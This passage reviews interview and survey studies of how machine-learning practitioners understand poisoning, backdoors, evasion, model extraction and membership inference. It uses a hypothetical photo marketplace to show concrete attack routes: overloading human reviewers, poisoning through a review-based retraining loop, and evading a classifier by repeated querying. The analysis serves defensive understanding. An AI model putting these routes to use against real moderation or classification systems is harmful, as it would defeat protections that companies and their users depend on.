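Several practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed assumed that security and privacy had little to do with their work on machine learning, which seems to be the opposite mistake. One data engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields", a broader claim that would also separate machine learning from security. A data scientist who worked on financial forecasts and faulty car parts agreed that data shouldn't leak but didn't think there was "anything specific to models".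 Another, who worked on summarising documents, said after hearing the definition that they knew of security issues "at data level" but had never heard of any at the model level.

Some practitioners keep machine learning security and IT security apart, while others confuse the attacks that belong to each. Both follow from the idea that security means keeping intruders out of computers. A person who builds models and holds this idea sees security as somebody else's job and has little reason to learn about it. If an interviewer then describes an attack on a model, the person imagines a break-in, because that is the only kind of attack they know.

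At one bank, the security team was isolated from the data scientists. A data scientist and manager there said that the two lived "in two different sets of worlds", but wasn't very concerned about attacks on models, because the security team would be "a first line of defense" before anything reached the data scientists. Yet clients could send inputs to the bank's models and receive the outputs, and a dishonest client could use this access to try to extract information about the training data. That client would be using the system as intended, so a team that watches for intruders might have no reason to notice.

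Another participant, an engineer at a contracting company that offered its models through an exposed API, said something very similar to P20. The engineer thought adversarial examples were a concern but believed they "can only happen on the backend of our company", meaning the servers and databases that customers don't see. The engineer reasoned that an attacker would need enough access to modify the company's data, and that the company would then have more serious problems. Mink and colleagues point out that an attacker could probably construct such examples through the API alone.

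This makes it less likely that the mistake was peculiar to a few European start-ups, since Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers on five continents. The two studies aren't completely independent, though. Mink and colleagues adapted their definition and examples of attacks from Bieringer and colleagues. Several of the misconceptions appeared while they were presenting this material, and they resolved them only after a detailed discussion. Perhaps the explanation was unclear in both studies, or perhaps a short definition isn't enough to stop practitioners from thinking of these attacks as break-ins. In either case, sending them a one-page list of attacks is unlikely to correct the misconception.

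### ISO 27001 and AI in 2025

In more recent interviews, some people who work in IT security distinguished it from machine learning security themselves. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about data, ethics and regulation. Several discussed ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security that outside auditors use to certify companies.

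Two of the 15 participants thought that assessments such as ISO 27001 were insufficient for AI. One participant argued that the standard doesn't address threats specific to AI and can't be updated to do so in its present form, and that it assesses a system at one point in time, which doesn't suit systems that keep changing. The second criticism fits the audits better than the standard, which the paper's literature review describes as requiring continuous monitoring and improvement. Another participant complained that customers can visit a data centre and still have to take its security on trust. That is a problem for anyone who rents servers, whether or not they use AI.

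Three participants found existing security measures sufficient for at least some aspects of AI systems. One of them mentioned backup buildings and plans for keeping systems running. A backup building can keep a classifier available after a fire, but the backup copy will have any backdoor that was in the original.

Three participants also mentioned data poisoning or adversarial attacks. All of them worked in IT infrastructure or cyber security, as did both participants who considered ISO 27001 insufficient. Of the three who were satisfied with existing measures, one worked in product design, one in customer support and one in cyber security. A background in conventional security therefore doesn't seem to blind people to attacks on machine learning, and it may help them see what their usual tools miss. However, McCormack and colleagues relied mainly on technical staff for their findings on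 security, which may partly explain the pattern. They also interviewed no machine learning engineers, so the study doesn't show whether the people who build models had become any clearer since 2022 about the boundary between machine learning security and IT security.

### When a break-in is the right thing to worry about

A break-in is sometimes the right threat to consider, because an intruder may be able to edit the training data or copy the model file directly. The four remarks are therefore not necessarily confused. A malicious Python module that runs during training could alter the data or the model, which is close to what P11 described. A participant in the 2025 interviews similarly compared interference with AI development pipelines to attacks on a software supply chain.

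Whether the picture of an intruder is good enough depends on what outsiders can already do without breaking in:

- For evasion, it matters whether an outsider can influence an input to the model.
- For poisoning and backdoors, it matters whether an outsider can influence the training data.
- For extraction and membership inference, it matters whether an outsider can choose inputs and see the answers.

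Passwords and patches are a sensible place to start if an attacker needs a break-in or an insider's help to attack the model. But if the attacker needs neither, a practitioner who thinks only of intruders will miss the easier route.

If P12's company trained its models only on records that its own staff produced and kept in Google's cloud, getting through the cloud's defences would be one of the few ways to poison them, and the remark would be sound. If the company also trained on customers' reviews or clicks, a group of customers could poison the data without touching the infrastructure. Bieringer and colleagues don't give enough detail about P12's system to tell which is the case. They judge the remark to be a mix-up based on how poisoning usually works, which may be unfair to P12.

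Malicious modules are a real danger, but P11's claim that they are "the only way" would be hard to defend even at a company with no outside data, because an employee who labels the data could also plant a backdoor. Someone who believed P11 would check the software carefully and never look at the training examples.

P18's company had an API, so membership inference was conceivable without a break-in. The attack would have depended on who could use the API and how much its outputs revealed, but the paper doesn't report either.

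For P20, checking who holds the keys isn't enough, because the person who supplies an input may not be the person who sends it. If the photograph company from the beginning closed its API to the public and had sellers email their pictures to staff, who uploaded them, no seller would have a key. But if somebody altered a picture of a knife to pass as harmless, an employee with a valid login would still send it to the classifier.

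Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat the two kinds of security separately. They suggest that tools for practitioners should either require a dedicated audit for each or combine the countermeasures. Separate audits would prevent practitioners from citing a firewall as proof that their machine learning is secure. But practitioners would first have to sort threats into two categories, and the remarks above suggest that some would find this difficult.

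A combined audit could start from what people already worry about. P6 didn't want anyone to steal the company's models, which is a clear concern even without a named attack. The next step would be to list every way someone could do that, from copying the file off a server or a phone to training a substitute on the model's answers.

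## What practitioners know and say about each attack

Most of the 15 practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed had heard of the common attacks on machine learning, yet five of them didn't mention the subject until asked. People can also fear an attack they misunderstand. The answers differ considerably from one attack to the next.

### What comes to mind

After the interviews, 14 of the 15 participants rated how well they had known each attack before the study. They could choose "never heard", "heard of" (able to put the attack into context), "dabbled in" (able to explain it in a five-minute talk) or "familiar" (able to write down the mathematics). Most had heard of evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model stealing. Only one person claimed to be "familiar" with any attack, and that attack was evasion.

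An engineer can protect a classifier against altered photographs without being able to write out the search for the smallest change to the pixels, so low familiarity ratings don't necessarily mean poor defenses. Participants also rated their own familiarity after reading and discussing a sheet of attacks, when it is hard to remember what one knew an hour earlier. The questionnaire combined poisoning and backdoors in one item, so the ratings don't show how many participants knew of backdoors in particular. It listed "neural trojans", which are much the same as backdoors, separately, and few participants had heard of them.

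Practitioners in other studies knew less. Nearly half of the 21 whom Mink and colleagues interviewed for their 2023 study did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only five of the 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' 2020 study claimed a working knowledge of it. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a person can know that spammers fool filters without knowing the field's name, and "working knowledge" means more than having heard of something.

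The 2022 survey of 139 people allows a comparison between the attacks that respondents named by themselves, when asked for their most pressing security challenges, and those they considered relevant once they had read a description. The percentages below are calculated from the number of explanations that Grosse and colleagues report:

| Attack, in the questionnaire's order | Mentions in reply to the open question | Explanations of why it is relevant | Explanations of why it is not | Share "relevant" |
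|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 7 | 69 | 51 | 58% |
| Evasion | 3 | 54 | 49 | 52% |
| Backdoors | 0 | 43 | 49 | 47% |
| Membership inference | 0 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Model extraction | 1 | 45 | 40 | 53% |

The two zeros are inferred from the researchers' list of codes for the open question, which has no entry for backdoors or membership inference. Presumably nobody named either attack, though a reply about backdoors could have been coded as poisoning. The number of people who wrote an explanation fell with every attack, from 120 to 85, probably because they grew tired of writing. The shares are therefore a better guide than the raw counts, and they are all close to half.

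About 130 people answered the open question, and at most 11 of them, or 8%, named one of these attacks. The count could be low because few respondents knew about the attacks or because few were worried about them. Forty respondents said they had taken a course in adversarial machine learning, so at least 29 people who had taken one gave some other answer. They had presumably learned about poisoning and evasion but didn't consider them their most pressing problem.

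### Poisoning and backdoors

The practitioners who talked about poisoning mostly understood that it works through the data. P16, who worked in business intelligence, correctly described who might attack, what they would target and how they would get in. P16 imagined a competitor who might "screw our labeled dataset", and said the company did not "blindly trust feedback from the user".

P12, the participant who thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud, also said "maybe the poisoning will be for the neural network". Bieringer and colleagues point out that P12 associates a general attack with one kind of model, despite having completed lectures on adversarial machine learning. Early research on poisoning targeted simpler models, such as support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary. A company that believed P12 might replace its neural network with a simpler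 model and stop worrying about who supplies the training data.

The remark can be read more charitably. Backdoors, which the participants' sheet listed under poisoning, are more common in research on neural networks, because these flexible models can learn an extra pattern without getting worse at their ordinary task. P12's project may also have had several components, of which only the neural network seemed exposed. The "maybe" suggests that P12 was thinking aloud, and one sentence is weak evidence of what P12 believed.

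P9, whose company let users upload images, used the word "poisoning" to describe evasion. P9 said people might upload unsafe pictures or "try to get around something", but the company hadn't seen much of this, "so it's not really a concern, poisoning". Getting an unsafe picture past a check is evasion, and it becomes poisoning only if the company later trains on the picture. P9 didn't say whether the company did. The researchers had a code for participants who confused one attack on machine learning with another, but they don't report how often they used it.

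In the survey, respondents most often considered poisoning relevant because it fitted their own application (10 codes). For example, one respondent who used AI for security called tampered training data "one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system". Nine codes concerned harm to the model's performance. These are weaker evidence, because some respondents may have repeated the description they had just read, which said that the attacker alters training data "to harm model performance during deployment". Other reasons went beyond the description, with four codes for wrong decisions based on a poisoned model, three for financial loss and three for bias or unfairness.

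Two respondents described experiences that show a good grasp of poisoning. One reported that a partner company's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work. This is poisoning by people with legitimate access to the labels. The other had seen "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one overrepresented family of malware made a new model worse than the previous one, and traced the problem to a badly configured filter. This respondent understood the mechanism and knew that it counts as an attack only when someone causes it deliberately.

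Mink and colleagues found a mistake about exposure to poisoning rather than its mechanism. Several participants considered their data internal and therefore safe, although they did not know whether anyone had protected it. One data scientist described getting documents from a client "and then we train". Data stored on a company's own servers can still come from outside, as every photograph at the marketplace does.

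Respondents had more trouble with backdoors. Some explained the mechanism well, one describing it as "like adding some conditions on prediction". But in six of the explanations of why backdoors were relevant, respondents took them for a performance problem without an attacker, "because this may happen unintentionally". This is partly right, because a model can learn a similar association by accident. If every photograph from one honest seller of kitchen scissors carried the same watermark, the marketplace's classifier might learn that the watermark means "allowed". Nobody would have planned this, and quite possibly nobody would ever notice, whereas a dealer who plants a yellow star as a trigger knows exactly what it does.

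Another six codes were for bias, which is again a familiar worry about machine learning in general. Only four replies, apparently not counting those about bias, argued from the damage a backdoor would do. Grosse and colleagues note that respondents made such arguments more often for every other attack. This may be because the description they were given, that the model "outputs a chosen class whenever a particular pattern is present", is accurate but doesn't explain why anyone would want that, so respondents had to think of a motive themselves.

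### Evasion

P1, who worked in human resources, described evasion as "injecting malicious data" to make the model "predict the wrong things". P1 was right about the effect, but "injecting malicious data" could equally describe poisoning, and the two attacks need different defences. P4, who worked in cybersecurity, couldn't yet imagine how evasion would apply in real life, "since we are pretty close on our development". If P4 meant "closed", P4 thought that keeping development private kept attackers out, but evasion doesn't require access to the development process. Other participants in the two interview studies thought of evasion as a break-in.

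The survey revealed a different misunderstanding. Six codes were for respondents who considered evasion relevant but not a security issue. One of them wrote that "it may be a case of overfitting", which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Only that quotation mentions overfitting, so the other respondents may not have made the same diagnosis.

A model can fail on an odd photograph when nobody means any harm, and from the outside this may look identical to evasion. The two differ in how often they happen and to whom. Suppose the marketplace's classifier misses one knife in a hundred. That rate holds for honest and careless sellers, but not for a dealer who keeps altering a picture until it passes, because he can reuse the version that works. An engineer who mistakes evasion for overfitting will collect more training data and see accuracy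 rise, which may do little to stop the dealer. Mink and colleagues make the related point that the usual measures of model quality, such as precision and recall, have no bearing on whether an attacker could fool the model.

Some participants came close to testing for evasion without thinking of it as security. One data scientist would finish a model and invite colleagues to try any input they liked, offering a treat to whoever broke it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Like attackers, these testers were searching for inputs that produce wrong outputs. But they were looking for accidental failures, and were unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that a determined attacker would use.

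The survey's wording probably also caused some confusion. It described evasion as "altering test data to harm model performance during deployment", and then explained that the trained model receives specially crafted inputs. In research papers, "test data" can mean any input to a finished model, but in a company it usually means the examples a team holds back to check a new model before release. A respondent who read it that way would picture somebody tampering with the evaluation files. Five replies mentioned training data instead (one said it was "usually high quality"), and Grosse and colleagues attributed these to confused threat models. Eleven codes were for the objection that an attacker couldn't access the data. At least some of these respondents may have thought the question was about their evaluation set and answered it sensibly.

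The researchers also had trouble distinguishing accidents from attacks. They counted three reports of evasion in the wild. Two concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but the respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, which evasion requires. The third was about people who spam a recruitment system to improve their chances in a job search, which fits the definition much better.

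As with poisoning, the most common reason for taking evasion seriously was harm to the model's performance (11 codes), which the description had again mentioned. Wrong decisions, the ease of the attack and the difficulty of defending against it had four codes each. Three codes were for unfairness or bias, which seems an odd worry about an input that somebody crafted for a single occasion. It makes more sense if the respondent was thinking of an ordinary fault that makes a model fail for certain groups of people.

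### Model extraction

Practitioners seem to have had the least trouble understanding model extraction. P9 said the sender of the 100,000 images would finally "try to build a model from that". P16 worried that a customer might "ask a lot of questions to the API".

Researchers use "model reverse engineering" for working out how a model was built, such as its architecture, and "model stealing" for copying what it does. Practitioners tend to use the two terms interchangeably, though they understand the attacks better than this suggests. In the interviews, reverse engineering came up twice, both times together with model stealing. A large retailer with a proprietary algorithm told Kumar and colleagues in 2020 that it would be "worrisome if someone can reverse engineer it", and a survey respondent feared that clients would reverse-engineer the company's models. The confusion is mostly harmless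 because limiting and monitoring queries makes both attacks harder.

Respondents who considered extraction relevant wrote about what they could lose. Eight codes were for intellectual property, five for general damage to the business, five for a competitor's profit, four for financial loss and three for leaked business information. These 25 codes are more than half of those on which the coders agreed. One respondent expected competitors to match the company's results "with minimum efforts", and another pointed out the cost of training very large networks. The description of the attack mentioned none of these losses. It said only that someone with access to an API could copy the model's functionality by observing inputs and outputs.

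Answers to the open question had already shown the same pattern. One named model stealing, but seven named protecting intellectual property as a pressing challenge. Grosse and colleagues counted those seven under organisational matters. At least some of these respondents were probably thinking of their models. A count of named attacks would miss them, although a one-sentence explanation might have been enough for them to see that a customer could copy a model.

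Extraction is easier to understand than a backdoor because people know what a copy is and why a competitor would want one, and they can follow the attack without knowing how training works. The respondent who called extraction technically a "no brainer" probably wouldn't have said the same about a backdoor that relies on a hidden association between a star and a label.

### Membership inference

After reading about membership inference on the interview sheet, P19 said "I maybe need to learn more about this membership". But after reading a description, survey respondents gave a clearer reason for worrying about this attack than about any other. Twenty-one codes were for a data breach, the most for any reason in the survey's relevance questions. Three more were for breaking regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

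Respondents were right that membership inference is about privacy, but many seem to have overestimated what it reveals. One feared "de-anonymizing data", and another thought an attacker could query the model "to generate training data". Membership inference does neither by itself. The insurer with a client's photograph of a watch already has the photograph, and learns only whether it was probably in the training data. An attacker who wants to reconstruct records from a model needs a different and usually harder attack, such as model inversion. Another respondent mixed the two, writing that someone could "reverse engineer the inputs" and also find out who "is/isn't included", though only the latter is membership inference.

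The researchers' explanations encouraged the mistake. The interview sheet gave the attacker's goal as identifying "individual samples from or even the whole training set", and the survey described it as obtaining "crucial information about the used training data". A careful reader could conclude from either that the data itself leaks out. This mistake matters for defence because a company that expects whole records to escape may remove names from its data and think the problem is solved, even though an insurer who already holds the photograph doesn't need the name.

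One respondent wrote that membership inference would let clients learn things about their competitors that they normally wouldn't. If a company trains one model on several clients' records, a client who has obtained a rival's document could test whether the rival is a customer too. Three codes were for this kind of leaked business information. It is a better reason to worry about membership inference than most of those involving personal data, because here membership itself is the secret.

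Another respondent, asked about membership inference, described users who tested different comments to learn what would trigger the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared their findings to help others get past the filters. These users were preparing for evasion. Both attacks start with sending queries and studying the answers, but membership inference aims to find out whose comments were in the filters' training data.

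Practitioners were thinking about privacy well before anyone described membership inference to them. In the interviews, P6, P12 and P18 mentioned the GDPR before the researchers had asked about the attack. In the survey, 17 codes in the replies to the open question were for sensitive data, in addition to those for privacy. But these practitioners didn't realize that a model's outputs can reveal information even after the company has secured the data.

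### Why organisations still feared poisoning and theft

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would affect them most. Poisoning received ten votes, model stealing six, model inversion and backdoors four each, membership inference three, and adversarial examples (also called evasion) two. The other five attacks on the list received none. They included physical-world adversarial examples, such as an altered road sign, and exploiting software dependencies, which is similar to P11's fear of wicked Python modules.

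Organisations feared poisoning and model theft most, while hardly anyone in the later survey named either one unprompted. The two findings are compatible because Kumar and colleagues went through the list of attacks with everyone before asking. At most five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the field, so most were choosing between attacks they knew little about, but they could still tell which outcomes would harm them. The retailer, for example, could worry about losing its proprietary algorithm without knowing how extraction works. A financial technology company that worried about its product recommendations mentioned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and the researchers suspect that Tay's fame explains some of the overall concern about poisoning.

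Practitioners can choose an attack from a list without being very worried about it. One security analyst in the same study said the company's main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

The order of the ranking is less reliable than it is usually taken to be. Poisoning got ten choices and model stealing got six, but if the two were equally feared, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 45% of the time. For the ten-to-two split between poisoning and adversarial examples, the figure is about 4%. That is more convincing, but it compares the top of the ranking with the lowest attack that got any choices. Inversion and membership inference together got seven choices, against 14 for poisoning and backdoors, so the table doesn't support Kumar and colleagues' statement that organisations "care most" about attacks that could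 breach privacy. The statement may rest on what people said in the interviews.

Poisoning comes first in both studies, and Grosse and colleagues present their ratings as confirming the earlier result. The studies differ on evasion. It got two of 29 choices in 2020, but 52% of those who gave a reason in the survey considered it relevant, about the same share as for extraction. The question format explains much of the gap, since organisations could choose only one attack in 2020, while survey respondents rated five separately. The samples also differed, and Kumar and colleagues mention no organisation in the 2020 study that depended on cars or drones.

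The claim that practitioners "rarely consider" an attack could mean several things. If it means that they haven't heard of the attack, it is false for the common attacks among the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed. It is closer to the truth among the freelancers in the 2023 study, although the researchers asked them about the field and not about each attack. If it means that practitioners see no danger in the attack, the survey results contradict it for all five attacks, since roughly half of those who gave a reason found each one relevant to their work, although some of their concern was about the wrong thing, such as overfitting.

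The claim holds up if it means that the attack seldom comes to mind as a pressing problem. That was true of every attack in the survey, including poisoning, which only about one respondent in 20 named. The order of the attacks is less certain, because with seven mentions against three, chance could easily have put evasion ahead of poisoning. The evidence is strongest for backdoors and membership inference, which apparently nobody named.

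## How practitioners place attacks in the whole pipeline

Bieringer and colleagues write in their abstract that the practitioners they interviewed saw security "in the context of entire workflows", whereas most academic research deals with individual models. This is the study's second main finding. Eleven of the 15 participants described their project as a sequence or flow of steps, six described several models or pipelines, and five placed the pipeline inside a larger system. Some participants count in more than one group.

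The figure of 11 is the least surprising. The interviewers asked participants what kind of pipeline they used and invited them to draw the topics "and relationships between them". A pipeline is a sequence of steps, so anyone who answered the question would tend to describe one. The six are better evidence, because none of the questions suggested that a project should have several models. P6, who worked in business intelligence, said the pipeline "forks into a number of different directions" and drew arrows within and between models. The interviewers may have prompted some of the five by also asking who else worked on the project and which part was crucial to the business.

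Twelve of the 15 participants drew parts of the pipeline that the researchers hadn't expected. P3, P7 and P11 drew the capture of data, and P1, P9, P12 and P20 drew a database. Five participants talked about the environment where the finished model runs. P14, for example, mentioned an API "on several kinds of hardware architectures". Two participants' pipelines matched the researchers' diagram, including P4's, which listed "data", "training", "testing" and "visualization".

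These parts are all ordinary, and academic research gives the pipeline some attention. Bieringer and colleagues' own diagram shows each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step where the attack takes effect. Practitioners therefore differ from researchers in degree, because they drew more of what surrounds the model.

### Four drawings

P11 marked some attacks in red before reading the sheet of attacks, then added evasion, backdoors and membership inference in blue, with labelled arrows and written notes. The word "backdoor" points to the Python modules, which reflects the misunderstanding described earlier. P11 could place it there only because the drawing showed more than the model. The drawing also included data capture, where a poisoning attack might actually begin.

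P16 added all the colours to the drawing after seeing the attacks: red for evasion, purple for reverse engineering and blue for membership inference. Purple rectangles mark the pipeline's input and output as possible starting points, and red and blue arrows show how the other attacks would develop. Bieringer and colleagues also connect the rectangles with poisoning, but they assign it no colour in their caption. P16 explained poisoning correctly in conversation, so the drawing alone understates what P16 knew.

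P18 connected all the parts of the pipeline in sequence with arrows but added no threats, even after reading the sheet. P18 also said that "we do not really protect the machine learning part". Evidently, a person can see a project as a sequence of steps without seeing any attack move through it. The count of 11 describes how participants see their projects and doesn't measure how many see attacks the same way.

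P10, who worked in cybersecurity and was among the participants most alert to these attacks, marked the important parts of the workflow in blue and possible starting points for attacks in red. It is unclear from the caption whether P10 made the red marks before or after seeing the sheet. P10 also reported that criminals were already committing fraud by "using gaps in the AI or the processes", and gaps in the processes can't be found by looking only at the model.

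### Weak points and chains of events

P9 and P20 marked whole steps of their workflow as vulnerable. These marks are structural because they identify a part of the system without explaining what happens there. P1 drew a "data injection attack" as three consecutive red arrows, each leading from one part of the pipeline to the next, and gave a similar drawing and an explanation for every attack the interviewers presented. These are functional components because they show how an attack proceeds. The researchers had not expected practitioners to draw attacks with a start and a target.

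If the engineer at the photograph company puts a red cross on "uploads", she might mean a picture of a knife altered to pass the classifier, or pictures with yellow stars that will spoil next month's training. The two need different defences. If she instead draws arrows from the upload to the photograph collection, from there to training, and from training to the new classifier, she can only mean poisoning or a backdoor. A colleague can then check whether each arrow is right, which is hard to do with a cross, and ask what would interrupt it.

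The researchers coded attacks in the drawings as "causal" or "pointwise". Their appendix on structural and functional components gives P1 and P16 as examples of causal thinking but doesn't report how many drawings received each code. A drawing without arrows is also weak evidence that a participant didn't see how an attack's steps connect, since P9 only marked steps but described model extraction aloud as a complete chain. A person who can trace an attack may not worry about it. P1, for example, considered evasion a low priority.

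The marks cluster at the pipeline's input, the model and the deployment environment. Bieringer and colleagues report a "wide overlap" between participants but give no counts. They call all three places starting points for attacks, which makes sense for the input and the deployment environment, where outsiders interact with the system. An outsider can start at the model only by obtaining the model file. Most attacks do their harm at the model, and some participants may have marked it because they most wanted to protect it.

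### The photograph company, drawn twice

A researcher who studies evasion can look at the photograph company's classifier, f, on its own, with a photograph x as its input. They can then measure how small a change to x makes f misclassify it, how many queries it takes to find that change, and how much a defence raises either number. Extraction and membership inference also fit this view because they need only f's inputs and outputs. Poisoning fits less well, because the researcher can assume that an attacker controls 1% of the training data, but this view doesn't show how the attacker would get that data into the training set.

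Now suppose the company has grown and receives 20,000 photographs a day. A new model, c, finds the main item in each photograph and crops the picture to it. The classifier then labels the crop, so the automatic decision is f(c(x)). If the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, a member of staff decides instead. About 400 photographs a day need this review, and the staff can handle 500. Because the reviewed photographs have the most reliable labels, the company uses only those to train next month's classifier.

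A seller can list a knife for sale in this system without fooling the classifier. He photographs the knife at the edge of a table, next to a large saucepan. The cropping model crops the photograph to the saucepan and the classifier correctly labels the crop "allowed", but buyers see the whole photograph. No test of the classifier would reveal the problem, and making the classifier more robust wouldn't solve it.

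A rival marketplace could overload the reviewers. If it uploads 300 deliberately ambiguous pictures a day, such as letter openers half covered by a cloth, the queue grows to 700, 200 more than the staff can check. Suppose the company publishes overdue photographs to avoid annoying honest sellers. If the staff pick photographs at random, a picture of a real knife in the queue then has about a 29% chance (200/700) of going online unchecked. The weakness is the rule about overdue photographs, which isn't part of either model.

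The choice of training data gives attackers another route. An attacker who uploads 40 ambiguous photographs a day contributes only 0.2% of all uploads. But all 40 go to review, where they make up 9% of the 440 photographs that become new training data. The reviewers will label most of them correctly, which limits the damage, but the attacker still influences what the next classifier learns from, as in clean-label poisoning.

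P14 described a loop much like this one. When the model's confidences showed "high entropy", the company sent the data back "to train a second version of the algorithm", and P14 drew an arrow from a box labelled "CPU" at the end of the pipeline to "raw data" at the beginning. Entropy measures how unsure a model is. With two labels and a confidence of p in one of them, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

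which is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and about 0.19 bits when p = 0.97. The photograph company's rule of reviewing everything below a confidence of 0.9 is the same as reviewing everything with an entropy above about 0.47 bits. P14 saw the loop as a way to improve the model. It would also be a way in for a poisoner if outsiders could supply the data, since they would only have to send examples that the model found difficult.

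Drawing the whole pipeline can also rule attacks out. If the classifier labels a photo of a knife "allowed, 0.6", the attack has succeeded against the classifier, but the pipeline sends the photo to a person who can see the knife. The cropping step may also remove some of the pixels that the seller altered. And if the company tells sellers only the final decision, the insurer with the photograph of a watch no longer gets the confidence score that the membership inference attack uses. Tests on an isolated classifier can therefore overstate the danger of some attacks and miss others.

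### What a broad view can miss

A diagram of the larger system would have an arrow from the classifier to the reviewers, labelled "if unsure". A tampered photograph may never reach those reviewers, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. The seller can keep altering the picture until the classifier returns "allowed, 0.99", and the knife is then listed without review. Someone looking at the diagram could easily assume instead that tampering lowers the classifier's confidence and so sends the photograph to a person. Anyone who has studied the classifier by itself will know that this is wrong, because raising the confidence of a wrong answer takes the same kind of search as producing one, with a slightly different goal.

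Membership inference is also easy to overlook on such a diagram, because the leak comes from the trained model's parameters. The diagram could include every server, database and reviewer without showing those parameters.

Some participants who thought broadly were vague about threats. P19 said the threat was "everywhere", and the threat P14 described is hard to interpret in technical terms. P19's answer may well be true, but it doesn't help a company decide which part to fix. Bieringer and colleagues claim in the study's appendix, as they did in the 2021 version, that participants could "precisely locate" where any attack on machine learning would start. That claim is hard to reconcile with P19's answer, or with P18, who drew no threats. It would be safer to say that many participants could point to a place once the interviewers had named an attack.

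P19 and P14 had both completed courses in machine learning and reported some study of adversarial machine learning, and P19 had also completed courses in security. Their vagueness may have come from trying to cover a whole system in a few sentences rather than from a lack of knowledge. Two participants are too few to show that breadth causes vagueness, and someone with a narrow view can also be vague.

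Bieringer and colleagues distinguish breadth, or how much of the system a person includes, from technical detail, or how closely the person describes each part. In the 2021 version, they reported that some participants explained their applications almost at the level of code while others stayed general, regardless of how much they knew. Participant P14 shows why the distinction is needed. P14's account was broad and fairly technical, covering entropy, hardware and a feedback loop, but the threat it described is hard to identify.

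At the photograph company, an engineer might know every layer of the classifier but not what happens to overdue photographs. The manager of the reviewers might know what happens to them but never have heard of a confidence score. The engineer could predict the knife that passes with 0.99 and the manager could predict the flood of letter openers, but neither would be likely to think of the attack the other could predict.

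### Researchers who argue for the wider view

Some researchers had criticised the focus on single models before these interviews appeared. Evtimov and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argued that threat models, which state what an attacker wants, knows and can do, should cover the whole system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, and many academic attacks need one. According to the summary of their work in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), people from industry and academia looked for an attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack and couldn't identify one.

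That is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Attackers don't publish their methods, and attacks that use gradients typically make changes too small for people to notice, so investigators are more likely to find crude attacks. The result still suggests that crude methods often work, which is reason enough for a company to deal with them first.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) continues the argument and cites both earlier papers. Grosse, one of the interview study's two lead authors, also co-wrote this paper, so its support for the wider view isn't independent of the interviews.

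More recent work on particular systems shows how much the answer depends on what surrounds the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attacks using gradients are impractical against models that watch network traffic for intrusions, because a real attacker can't see inside the model and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it. The model's inputs also depend on one another. For example, if the inputs include the number of packets in a connection, their total size and their average size, an attack that adjusts each number separately might arrive at 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 480 bytes, which no real traffic can produce. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack.

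These arguments don't apply to the photograph company, which answers queries from anyone with an account and accepts almost any arrangement of pixels. Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who makes random changes to a file, measures how the model responds and keeps the best version. The paper assumes that this attack otherwise works much like its gradient-based one, which uses the gradient to find the places in the file most worth changing. An attacker without gradients can therefore still optimise, but less efficiently.

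*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time. Retraining can help the company, because an altered photograph that passes in June may fail against July's classifier. But if the company trains on whatever went online without complaint, as it did when it was smaller, the knife photographs that passed in June will be labelled as allowed goods in July's training data.

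*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, and finds recurring reasons to doubt the risk. In some cases the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. The paper also describes how changes to a system's design could have reduced the risk in such cases, though these are its own judgements about what would have been worth the time and money.

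Bieringer and colleagues likewise conclude that the usual focus on the model "is of limited use in practice". Their interviews can't establish this, because they recorded how practitioners describe their systems, not which descriptions lead to better protection. At the photograph company, looking at the whole pipeline works well against the flood of letter openers, since holding back overdue photographs would stop it without changing a model.

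It helps less against the knife that passes with a confidence of 0.99. The staff have time to check about 100 more photographs a day, so they could check a random 0.5% of the roughly 19,600 that the system publishes or blocks automatically. If a dealer posted 50 altered knives, there would be a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) that the staff would check at least one of them. To do much better, the company would have to hire many more reviewers or make the classifier harder to fool.

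## Why many practitioners judge the attacks unlikely or already handled

A company will only pay to hire reviewers or harden a classifier if somebody there expects an attack, and many of the practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed didn't. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motivation or the ability, four said machine learning security was somebody else's responsibility, and nine believed that techniques they already used worked as defences; some people gave more than one of these reasons. Some also thought the attacks weren't relevant because they hadn't encountered any.

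In the survey of 139 people, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why an attack was irrelevant to them. The table counts the reasons on which both coders agreed. A dash means the researchers don't report the reason for that attack.

| Reason for calling the attack irrelevant | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach the data or the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
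| The attack doesn't fit the use case | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Doubts about the attacker | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A person checks the data | 5 | – | – | – |
| Some other defence is in place | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| The data isn't sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
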